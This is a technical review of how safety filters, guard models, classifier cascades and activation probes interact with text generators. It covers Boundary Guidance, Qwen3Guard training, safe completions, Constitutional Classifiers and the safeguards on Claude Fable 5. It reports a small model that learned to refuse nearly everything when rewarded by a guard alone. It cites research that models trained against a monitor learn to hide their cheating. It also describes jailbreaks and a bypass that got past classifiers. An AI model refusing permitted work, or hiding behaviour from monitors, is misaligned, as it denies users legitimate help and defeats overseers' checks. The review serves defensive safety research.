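Nobody will be able to repeat the 2021 experiment exactly, because Perspective is shutting down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the shutdown will come after December 31, 2026, partly due to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Jigsaw had retrained its Perspective classifier over the years without numbering the versions, and the scores changed as a result. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, and 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic. Comparing an old generator's published scores with a new generator's fresh ones could therefore have shown a large improvement that came entirely from the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study the classifier after it closes.

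## Boundary Guidance: training a generator to stay away from the threshold

Boundary Guidance, a method by Ball and Haupt, rewards a generator for outputs that a filter can classify confidently, whether as harmless or as harmful, in order to widen the margins on both sides of the threshold. Ball and Haupt argue that this is a better goal than the usual one of getting the filter to block less of the generator's output. They tested the method on generators with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and used the same filter throughout, so their results are also some of the closest evidence on how a generator's size affects a filter.

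### Why the threshold is the worst place to be

Suppose the filter's score is the true probability p that an output is harmful. As p rises, showing the output becomes less valuable, and blocking it becomes more valuable because the filter is less likely to have blocked something harmless. Ball and Haupt prove that, if all outputs are equally useful, the expected value of the whole system falls as p rises toward the threshold and increases again beyond it.

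For example, let showing harmless text be worth 1 and showing harmful text −4, and let blocking harmless text be worth −1 and blocking harmful text 0. Then

value of showing = (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p,

value of blocking = −(1 − p) = p − 1.

Allowing and blocking an output have equal value at p = 1/3, so the best filter blocks everything above that. The system's value is 1 when p is 0, falls to −2/3 at the threshold and rises to 0 when p is 1. An output at the threshold is risky whether the filter allows or blocks it. Moving the threshold doesn't help. If the operator sets it at 0.5, the value falls to −1.5 just below the threshold and jumps to −0.5 at it, so the worst outputs are still next to the threshold.

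The proof works for any numbers where showing an output gets worse and blocking it gets better as p rises. The first condition can fail if outputs differ in usefulness, because the detail that makes an answer useful often also makes it dangerous. Suppose a flat refusal is harmless but worth 0, while a partial answer has a 10% chance of being harmful and is worth 1 if harmless. The partial answer is closer to the threshold but has the higher expected value, 0.5.

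### What a generator learns from being blocked

Ball and Haupt argue that training a generator to avoid the filter often pushes its outputs towards the threshold. Their experiments don't establish this, because none of them trains a generator with that goal alone. Whether the claim is right depends on exactly what the training rewards.

Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the generator's original behaviour. With a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

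new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β).

In this example, the generator answers a harmful request in one of three ways, the threshold is 0.5, and β = 0.1. The last three columns give the ideal result under three rewards. The first reward is 1 for any output that passes the filter, the second subtracts the filter's score, and the third subtracts more the closer the score is to 0.5, as Boundary Guidance does when it uses only the guard.

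| Answer | Score | Before training | Pass or fail | Lower score is better | Further from 0.5 is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.01 | 2% | 20% | 95% | 3% |
| Half-answer | 0.45 | 8% | 80% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Plainly harmful | 0.95 | 90% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 97% |

Under the pass-or-fail reward, most answers end up just below the threshold, but the reward doesn't favor them over other answers that pass. Half-answers and refusals both pass, so half-answers stay four times as common as refusals, as they were before training. A generator that already refused most of the time would go on refusing. When the reward depends on the score itself, answers further below the threshold get a higher reward, so refusals become the most common response.

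A perfect filter would block all of the plainly harmful answers in the last column, so the column is less alarming than it looks. Real training stops well short of the ideal result, so the table shows only which way each reward pushes the generator.

The closest real test of the pass-or-fail reward comes from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts and gave it a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The model's refusal rate on a test set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The model lost hardly any ability at mathematics or coding, so it hadn't started refusing everything. It also hadn't settled on half-answers.

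That doesn't clearly refute Ball and Haupt, because Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. To create it, the Qwen team trained a strict and a lenient version of the classifier and found examples where the two disagreed. Answers with this label also earned 0, so the reward trained the model to keep some distance from text that the guard labeled unsafe. A filter with only two labels would have rewarded many of those borderline answers.

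### Four generators and one guard

Ball and Haupt trained three Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-9B. The guard was Llama Guard 2, whose probability of "unsafe" is t below, and a separate reward model estimated how helpful each answer was, u. The October 2025 version of the paper gives the reward as

R = u + t if t is at least 0.5, and R = u − t otherwise.

Read literally, this gives text that is certainly harmful a reward one point higher than equally helpful text that is certainly harmless. The version without the helpfulness term is symmetric. Its reward is −(1 − t) above the threshold and −t below it, so the highest reward is 0, at either end, and the lowest is −0.5, in the middle.

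The training set contained 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 plainly harmful questions. For each prompt, the generator wrote eight answers of at most 96 tokens, and the training reinforced those with higher rewards than the others. The test used 1,000 new prompts, divided equally among the three kinds. GPT-4.1 rated what a user would see with the filter in place, from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and 0 to 3 for harm. Each table cell gives the helpfulness rating, then the harm rating.

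| Reward used in training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 2.13, 0.27 | 2.72, 0.19 | 2.63, 0.07 | 2.77, 0.14 |
| Boundary Guidance | 2.26, 0.17 | 2.75, 0.04 | 2.66, 0.04 | 2.71, 0.03 |
| Guard only | 1.40, 0.01 | 2.75, 0.03 | 2.67, 0.01 | 2.80, 0.05 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.38, 0.15 | 2.76, 0.03 | 2.65, 0.11 | 2.79, 0.05 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harm in all four models. Helpfulness rose significantly in the smallest model and in Gemma, and didn't change significantly in the other two. Part of the reduction in harm came from the models refusing more often. On the plainly harmful questions, all three larger models became less helpful, and the 14-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score fell from 2.89 to 2.56. Doubling the guard's weight in the reward made almost no difference in the one model where Ball and Haupt tried it.

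The results in the bottom row don't fit the paper's explanation well. These models were trained on the helpfulness score alone, without the guard, yet the Qwen models became about as harmless as they did under Boundary Guidance. The smallest Qwen model did slightly better on both measures. Only Gemma clearly needed the guard, since training for helpfulness alone made it more harmful. So for three of the four models, most of the benefit may have come from a good reward model and had little to do with the threshold.

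With the guard as the only source of reward, the smallest model collapsed into refusing nearly everything. Refusing everything comes close to maximising that reward, because the guard should score a refusal near 0. This counts against Ball and Haupt's suggestion that the model was too small to optimise the reward. The incentive to refuse was probably weaker for the larger models. If their answers to ordinary requests already scored near 0, refusing would have brought no extra reward.

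The results also depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings also showed less harm in all four guard-only models, but they showed lower helpfulness for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen (3.03 to 2.79) and Gemma (2.96 to 2.76), where GPT-4.1's ratings had shown small gains. Only the largest model improved on both harm and helpfulness with both judges. The training algorithm matters as well. When Ball and Haupt repeated the guard-only run on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen with PPO, an older algorithm, neither measure changed significantly.

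### Making harmful answers easier to catch

If a filter works best on obvious cases, a generator could in principle help it by making its outputs as clearly safe or clearly harmful as possible. Ball and Haupt tried this in a variant whose reward also depends on the prompt. When the guard classified a prompt as unsafe, the generator received a higher reward for a more clearly harmful answer, on the theory that the filter would block it. For other prompts, it received a higher reward for an answer with a lower harm score.

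The filter blocked far more answers. For the largest model, the number blocked rose from 33 to 305 out of 1,000, but the average harm of the answers that got through also rose, from 0.14 to 0.27. Harm rose in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and in Gemma too. One answer that passed the filter gave tips for cheating on a maths exam. Helpfulness fell in all four models because users saw so many refusals.

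A rough calculation shows what probably went wrong. The averages above give the three kinds of prompt the same weights as in the training set, where jailbreaks make up half. With equal weights, to match the counts of blocked answers, the largest model's average harm went from about 0.18 to 0.34. Assume that every harmful answer that got through scored 2 and that the filter never blocked a harmless one. Then:

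| Qwen 14B | Blocked | Harmful and passed | Prevalence | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 88 | 12% | 73% |
| After prompt-aware training | 305 | 172 | 48% | 36% |

Under these assumptions, wider margins halved the filter's miss rate, but the generator's harmful answers became four times as common, so the filter let through about twice as many.

### Larger generators and blocked answers

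The counts for the untrained models are the most relevant to the effect of scale. At the same threshold, the same guard blocked 178 answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 88 from the 7-billion-parameter model, 55 from Gemma and 33 from the 14-billion-parameter model. The number of blocked answers fell by 81% from the smallest model to the largest, but average harm after filtering fell by only 48%, from 0.27 to 0.14.

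If the guard caught the same share of every generator's harmful answers, blocked harm and missed harm should fall by the same proportion. Missed harm fell less, which suggests that the larger model's harmful answers were harder to recognise. Giving the three kinds of prompt equal weight widens the difference, since harm then falls by only 34%. The same rough calculation as before gives an estimated miss rate for each model.

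| Generator | Blocked | Harmful and passed (estimate) | Miss rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 178 | 133 | 43% |
| Qwen 7B | 88 | 118 | 57% |
| Gemma 9B | 55 | 33 | 38% |
| Qwen 14B | 33 | 88 | 73% |

The percentages change if we assume a missed answer scores 1 or 3 instead of 2, but their order stays the same. Within the Qwen family, the miss rate rises with model size, but Gemma has the lowest rate even though it is bigger than two of the Qwen models. On the plainly harmful questions, average harm was 0.35, 0.42 and 0.33 from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, so the largest was hardly any safer than the smallest with the filter in place.

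The second judge, Gemini, contradicts this result, which would be worrying if it held up. Gemini rated the harm from the untrained models at 0.85 for the smallest and 0.12 for the largest. That 86% fall is slightly larger than the fall in blocked answers, so there is no sign that the guard missed a larger share. But Gemini's ratings are odd too, because they score the untrained 14-billion-parameter model as less helpful than the 0.5-billion one, so it is hard to say which judge to believe.

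Even GPT-4.1's ratings have other explanations. The smallest model may have written more harmless text that the guard blocked by mistake, which would inflate its count of blocked answers. Larger models also refuse better, and refusals lower both numbers without measuring the margins of the harmful answers that remain. An average harm score can't distinguish a few very dangerous answers from many mildly bad ones. The results also cover only two model families and one guard, which Meta has since replaced twice. The counts are a good reason to run a proper test with human labels, but they don't establish that larger generators produce smaller margins.

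### A guard that is confidently wrong

Boundary Guidance works only if the guard is more accurate far from its threshold than close to it. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this, and warn that current classifiers may not be accurate enough for very high-stakes uses even when they are confident. The overconfidence that Liu and colleagues found in the guards they tested supports this warning, as do the high toxicity scores that harmless text received in the detoxification study.

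In the worked example, suppose a filter gives an output a score of 0.05 when the true chance of harm is 50%. The filter shows the output, which has an expected value of 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5. Although the score is far from the threshold, this is worse than the expected value there, −2/3.

Training could make harmful outputs that the guard scores as safe more common. A harmful answer scored at 0.05 gets nearly as much reward as a harmless one, so if the generator happens to produce a style that the guard wrongly scores as safe, training reinforces it. Ball and Haupt cite earlier research on monitoring models' written reasoning, which found that too much training against a monitor can lead a model to hide its cheating. After training against a guard, wide margins under that guard are weak evidence of safety.

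An independent judge is a partial remedy, and both teams used one. Ball and Haupt rated answers with GPT-4.1. The Qwen team used WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model, rather than Qwen3Guard, in its main safety tests.

### Safe completions: replacing refusals with partial answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows, whereas earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse. Unlike Boundary Guidance, this approach to borderline requests may well bring outputs closer to the threshold.

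Their example is a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. It could come from someone planning a fireworks display. OpenAI's older model o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but flatly refused when the same request was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5 declined to give the numbers, but pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft questions for the equipment's manufacturer.

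The training teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then pays the model

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, while a minor one loses only part of the reward. An answer with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety earns 0.72, more than a perfectly safe answer with 0.5 for helpfulness. Boundary Guidance penalises outputs for being near a threshold, whereas this reward accepts a slightly borderline answer if it is useful enough. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a risk or suggesting a legal alternative, so a good refusal can also earn a lot.

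To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly malicious ones. It also made the safe answers more helpful, especially on malicious requests, where the other model usually just refused.

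The unsafe answers also became less severe. In a separate test on biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from OpenAI's o3 posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two products differ in many ways besides their safety training, so not all of this difference is due to safe completions. If a filter's scores reflect severity, milder violations will have smaller margins and the filter will miss a larger share of them, but each miss would do less damage, which the miss rate alone doesn't show.

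Reviewers outside OpenAI compared the models on 2,000 prompts and rated each answer unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. Safe-completion training moved answers out of the two unsafe categories and towards the safe end, so the ratings don't suggest that answers clustered at the boundary. The training cut the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third in the matched pair, and GPT-5's share was half of o3's. The reviewers used their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's policy, so a filter built around that policy could have a different boundary.

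Ball and Haupt object that safe-completion training ignores the filter that will later check the answers. They add that it needs a more expensive model to grade the answers, while Boundary Guidance needs only the guard's probability for a single token.

### Where partial answers fall

Partial answers are hard to judge. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on sets of requests that kept the task the same and changed only the apparent intent, from benign to ambiguous to malicious. A language model graded the responses. General answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe, even without step-by-step instructions, because they could still reveal how something works or where it is weak. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often. Small changes in the wording of an ambiguous request also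 often changed whether the response was safe.

"Partial answer" covers at least two kinds of text that probably have different margins. A generator that learns to be vague may end up closer to the threshold than one that learns to change the subject.

Other studies found disagreement over how to label such text. *BanglaShield* (2026), a safety benchmark for Bengali, had two language models judge 24,267 responses. The judges agreed on whether a response had complied with the request only 48.2% of the time, mainly because they treated partial and redirecting answers differently. They agreed on whether the model had behaved correctly 81.9% of the time, so much of the disagreement over compliance came from having to give a yes-or-no label to answers that fit neither.

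In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people and WildGuard labelled responses as refusals or not. When all three people agreed, WildGuard gave the same label 96.3% of the time. The people disagreed on roughly 11% of responses, typically ones that asked for clarification or offered partial help, and WildGuard labelled these as refusals. This suggests that a guard may give definite labels to responses that people find ambiguous.

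The Qwen team's second training run supports the same conclusion. It added a helpfulness score and penalised refusals, which lowered the refusal rate to 5.3%. The table gives the share of answers that each judge called safe.

| Qwen3-4B, without its reasoning mode | Refusals | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.9% | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| Reward from the guard only | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
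| Guard, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 5.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% |

The judges agreed when the model refused nearly everything but differed by about 12 percentage points when it answered, even though both considered it much safer than the original. Some of its answers must have been close enough to the line between safe and unsafe for the judges to classify them differently, although the judges may also have applied different standards.

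These studies record verdicts or severity ratings, but measuring a margin requires the filter's own score, so none of them shows where partial answers fall on a filter's scale. OpenAI's two matched models would be ideal for measuring this because they differ only in their safety training. Researchers could run one fixed filter over both models' answers and compare its scores with people's ratings. This would show whether safe completions replace a few dangerous outputs with many that the filter can't classify reliably.

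## Making the filter larger: Constitutional Classifiers and open guard models

If a stronger generator's outputs are harder to classify, the obvious remedy is a larger classifier. This worked for Anthropic when it increased only the classifier's size and kept its training the same. Comparisons of publicly available guard models often find that larger models do no better, or even do worse, but many of these comparisons conflate a model's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless text with its threshold setting.

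### Graduate-level chemistry

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to keep Claude from helping people make chemical weapons. Training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model writes example requests and answers for each topic, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One reads the user's request, and the other scores the answer as Claude writes it and stops Claude if the score passes a threshold.

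Both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and they guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%, but the system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of traffic.

Despite the low average, the filters blocked 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, compared with 1.50% of those in MMLU, a general test of knowledge. In the model with two bell curves, the typical harmless question was 2.17 spreads below the threshold on MMLU but only 0.64 below it on GPQA. Raising the threshold enough to bring the GPQA rate down to 1.50% would cause the filters to miss more harmful outputs. If those outputs had a mean margin of 2 and a spread of 1, the miss rate would rise from 2.3%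 to 32%.

A classifier can separate two texts only if it detects a difference between them. For example, it might recognise that a text describes making an organophosphorus compound, a family that includes both pesticides and nerve agents, but be unable to tell which compound it is. If half of such texts in its training data were harmful, it can do no better than score them all at 50%, which is a margin of zero at the usual threshold. A classifier that identified the compound correctly 95% of the time could score harmful texts at 95% and harmless ones at 5%, with margins of 2.9 and −2.9. Poor understanding therefore moves the scores of both harmful and harmless texts towards the threshold.

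This could raise a filter's false alarm rate after a model upgrade even if the filter doesn't change. If 5% of users' chemistry questions are as hard as GPQA's and the rest are like MMLU's, the filter blocks 2.7% of all their chemistry questions. If a more capable model attracts more experts and the share of hard questions rises to 30%, the filter blocks 8.9%.

Larger classifiers did better in two experiments. In the first, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data with the same settings. At a fixed limit on false alarms, the share of jailbreaks caught rose consistently with size. The second experiment held the catch rate fixed, and false alarms on both chemistry tests generally fell as the classifier grew. Moving a threshold can't reduce one kind of error while the other stays constant, so the larger classifiers were better at separating harmful from harmless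 text. However, the second experiment fixed the catch rate at only 20%. The finished system stopped about 95% of jailbreaks, and the gain from size could be quite different at that rate.

In the same paper, the output classifiers did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Sharma and colleagues suspect that many of the unfamiliar jailbreaks damaged the generator's ability to write sensible answers, and that the classifiers are more likely to flag clumsy answers. If they are right, a generator that stays coherent under the same attack would be harder to filter.

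Such damage can be severe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are also cases in which no filter with much less computing power than the generator can reliably recognise disguised harmful material.

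### Saving the large classifier for doubtful cases

Running a large classifier on every conversation is expensive. A cascade uses a cheap classifier first and calls the expensive one only when needed. Cunningham and colleagues' final system works in four steps:

1. A probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and scores the conversation while the model writes.
2. If the score stays below a first threshold, the answer goes through without another check.
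3. If the score passes that threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and the answer together.
4. The system takes a weighted average of the two log-odds scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

The probe can't block anything by itself, so its threshold can be low. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

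Google's cascade, designed by Kramár and colleagues, gives the probe more power. The probe decides clear cases either way, using two thresholds, and a Gemini model decides only the cases in between. To choose the thresholds, the researchers tried many pairs and compared the resulting errors, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Past a certain point, sending more cases to the language model increased the error, probably because the model's decisions were replacing the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable.

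Anthropic's design checks a harmless conversation again if it gets a very high probe score, while Google's doesn't. Neither design catches a harmful conversation with a very low probe score. If the first stage lets 2% of harmful conversations through and the second misses 5% of the rest, the cascade misses 6.9%, and improving the second stage can't bring that below 2%.

If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage once and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second, then

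average cost = c₁ + f · c₂.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade of two language models, the first using about a third as much compute as the second. About 10% of traffic reached the second model, so the cascade used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second model on everything. A probe uses almost no compute, so replacing the first model with a probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic lowers the average to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

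The compute used by the probe cascade is therefore almost proportional to the traffic that scores near or above the first threshold. Suppose the probe's scores for harmless conversations follow a normal distribution, and a change in traffic moves the mean half a standard deviation closer to that threshold. The escalated share rises from 5.5% to 13.6%, and compute rises to about two and a half times its earlier level, even if the final decisions stay as accurate as before.

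The table compares four of Anthropic's systems. The "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with its request. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
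| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the gains in robustness are less certain because serious jailbreaks were rare. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The probe system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems above it in the table.

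Size explains only part of the improvement. The exchange classifier read answers with a larger model than the first system used, but it also received the request, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. In another test, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks, with less compute, than combining two language-model classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's, so the two were less likely to miss the same attacks. On its own, though, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers.

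### Larger guards with lower accuracy

Some open guard models seem to get worse with size. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on the same 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. In two families, the smaller guard was more accurate. The last column of the table again gives an estimate of d, the separation between the bell curves.

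| Guard | Accuracy | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts caught | Separation (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 94.3% | 44.9% | 1.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 95.9% | 32.2% | 1.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% | 0.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 97.3% | 21.8% | 1.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard separates harmful from harmless prompts about twice as well as the 1-billion-parameter one. But its accuracy is lower, because it rarely flags anything and almost two-thirds of the test prompts were harmful. If only 1% of prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the larger guard would be right 96.5% of the time and the smaller one 64%. The smaller guard blocks more than a third of harmless prompts, so hardly anyone could use it at this setting.

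ShieldGemma's separation falls only slightly with size. Changing the template for the guard's instructions made ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy vary from 48.6% to 69.3%, a far larger difference than the gap between the two sizes.

In Google's test of Gemini models as classifiers, a larger model changed the balance of errors without separating the classes much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% of short cyberattack requests, compared with 8.6% for the smaller Flash, but it also raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions (6.7% against 14.1%). By the same calculation, the separation rises from 1.9 for Flash Lite, the smallest of the three, to 2.4 for Flash but only to 2.5 for Pro, so Pro differs from Flash mainly in where its cutoff falls.

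*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards with 110 million to 20 billion parameters on 79,331 prompts. The correlation between the logarithm of a guard's size and the share of harmful prompts it caught was 0.21. The paper concludes that size doesn't predict performance, but with only 14 guards, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

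They also ranked the guards by the share of harmful prompts caught, which depends heavily on the threshold. Qwen3Guard 4B came first with 84%, and ShieldGemma 2B caught only 45%. But the paper's precision figures imply false alarm rates of about 46% and 12%, respectively, which give a separation of 1.1 for both. Qwen3Guard also came first only because the researchers counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. If they had counted that label as safe, it would have caught 47% and come tenth.

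The larger guards still score poorly after adjusting for thresholds. Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) both have a separation of about 0.8, while DuoGuard (half a billion) reaches about 1.0. The benchmark may be partly responsible, because 85% of its prompts, including all the harmless ones, are snippets of web text from RealToxicityPrompts. Harsh and colleagues labelled these snippets harmful if their Perspective toxicity score was above 0.5, so the benchmark mostly measures agreement with Perspective, whose high scores can be wrong. A guard built to stop dangerous requests might reasonably pass a snippet that merely contains swearing.

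### Size and training recipe

Larger guards usually perform better when the training recipe is the same. ReasoningShield, a guard for models' written reasoning, was trained with one recipe at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on the borderline class, between clearly safe and clearly harmful, rose from 65.4% to 83.7%. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guards on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, also found that larger guards within a family consistently detected more harm.

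Making a guard model larger can bring only small gains. *UniGuard* (2026) applied one training method to the 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3Guard and tested them on kinds of safety checks that weren't in the training. The 4-billion-parameter version was only slightly better than the smallest, and the largest wasn't consistently better than the 4-billion-parameter version. The new training helped more than the extra parameters did, as the 4-billion-parameter version did much better than the original Qwen3Guard of the same size.

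Other comparisons also suggest that training can make up for small size. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that came within 1.7 points of the best average F1 on prompts in a comparison with models at least 23 times larger. *Exstill* (2026) compares its own guard with Qwen3Guard, both with 4 billion parameters. Its guard flagged 9.8% of harmless items, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate, and the two were within a point of each other at detecting harm.

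Sharma and colleagues improved their classifiers' robustness by more than 40% by adding examples of harmless topics to the training data, which taught the classifiers more precisely where the forbidden topics end. Their best classifiers started from a version of Haiku with no safety training. The researchers think that safety training teaches a model a broader definition of harm, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous, which then conflicts with the narrower definition in the constitution. Open guard models differ in all these respects as well as in size, so a comparison across developers can easily hide a real effect of size.

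The benefit of a larger classifier probably also depends on the task. Telling a pesticide from a nerve agent takes far more knowledge than recognising an insult. *EMBGuard* (2026), which trains guards for robots, found that specialised guards with 2 and 4 billion parameters matched or beat much larger general models at detecting risks, but that the quality of their hazard descriptions depended more on size. Larger classifiers may therefore help most with the expert-level text that a more capable generator can write.

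A guard's size may also affect which type of error increases when the text changes. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) translated the requests behind AI agents' actions and checked whether guards still judged the actions correctly. In guards with at least 12 billion parameters, the only significant changes were increases in false alarms. The share of attacks caught fell significantly only in guards with fewer than 10 billion. The paper attributes this to small guards no longer recognising attacks and larger ones becoming more likely to flag any action. It calls this a tendency because several small guards also blocked too much.

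### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used a low threshold to make up for the limits of its classifiers, which are smaller than Fable. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags, so it isn't a false alarm rate. It also can't be compared directly with the earlier cascade's 0.05% refusal rate, which was measured per query and covered fewer topics.

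Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the filters block, was much larger than in any previous launch. A more capable model might need a larger margin because its harmful text could do more damage. In the example for Boundary Guidance, showing harmless text was worth 1 and showing harmful text −4, and the best filter blocked anything with more than a 1 in 3 chance of being harmful. If harmful text from a stronger model does ten times the damage, showing it is worth −40 and the best threshold falls to 1 in 21.

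Sending requests to a weaker model lowers it further because false alarms cost less. Suppose the weaker model's answer is worth 0.5 when the request is harmless and 0 when it is harmful. Then

1 − 41p = 0.5(1 − p), which gives p = 1/81.

Moving the threshold from 1/3 to 1/81 raises every output margin by 3.7 in log-odds, even if the text and its scores don't change. A more capable generator can therefore change a filter's margins just because the operator worries more about misses and lowers the threshold.

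The large safety margin didn't prevent every bypass. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted exports of Fable 5 because Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the bypass had reached only low-risk behaviour inside the safety margin. Access returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

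In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut switches to a weaker model by 85%. Anthropic attributes the fall to both a better classifier and a boundary that lets more through. The announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so the fall doesn't show how much better the classifier separates harmful uses from harmless ones. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

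Anthropic also tried hiding one of the filters, which covered requests about developing frontier language models. A visible filter has to withstand users probing for its boundary, so a hidden one can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company called hiding the filter "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the filter visible.

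## Probes that read the generator's own activations

Developers who replace a generator can keep the same guard model but not the same probe, because the probe reads the generator's activations and a new generator computes different ones. The activation vector may even change length. For each token, a layer of Qwen2.5 outputs 896 numbers in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 8,192 in the 72-billion-parameter model. Replacing the generator changes both the generated text and the representation that the probe reads.

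When developers move to a new model, they can train a new probe on its activations or reuse the old one. Newly trained probes generally work better on larger models. Reused probes often still rank harmful text above harmless text, but their old thresholds can stop separating the two.

### A scaling law for retrained probes

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained two types of probe for each of 20 base models (models before post-training). The models were seven sizes of Qwen2.5, four each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, three of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3. One type was a logistic regression on the last token's activations at a single layer. The other, which Anthropic developed for its classifier cascade, reads every layer and scores every token.

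On many public datasets, a probe was already nearly perfect after 32 examples, or the labels ran out before it stopped improving. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets with up to a million labels each, made of pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one asks the same about stage money. The tasks are:

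- **Truth:** is a factual statement true or false?
- **Sycophancy:** is the assistant agreeing with a false claim?
- **Policy violation:** does a text break a given rule?
- **General harm:** is a request harmful?
- **Jailbreak:** is a request harmful when jailbreak text surrounds or disguises it?
- **Prompt injection:** is a request harmful when it sits inside an email, web page or other data that an AI agent reads?

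They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5. With a million labels, the error fell as a power of the model's size N, in billions of parameters:

E(N) = A · N^(−α).

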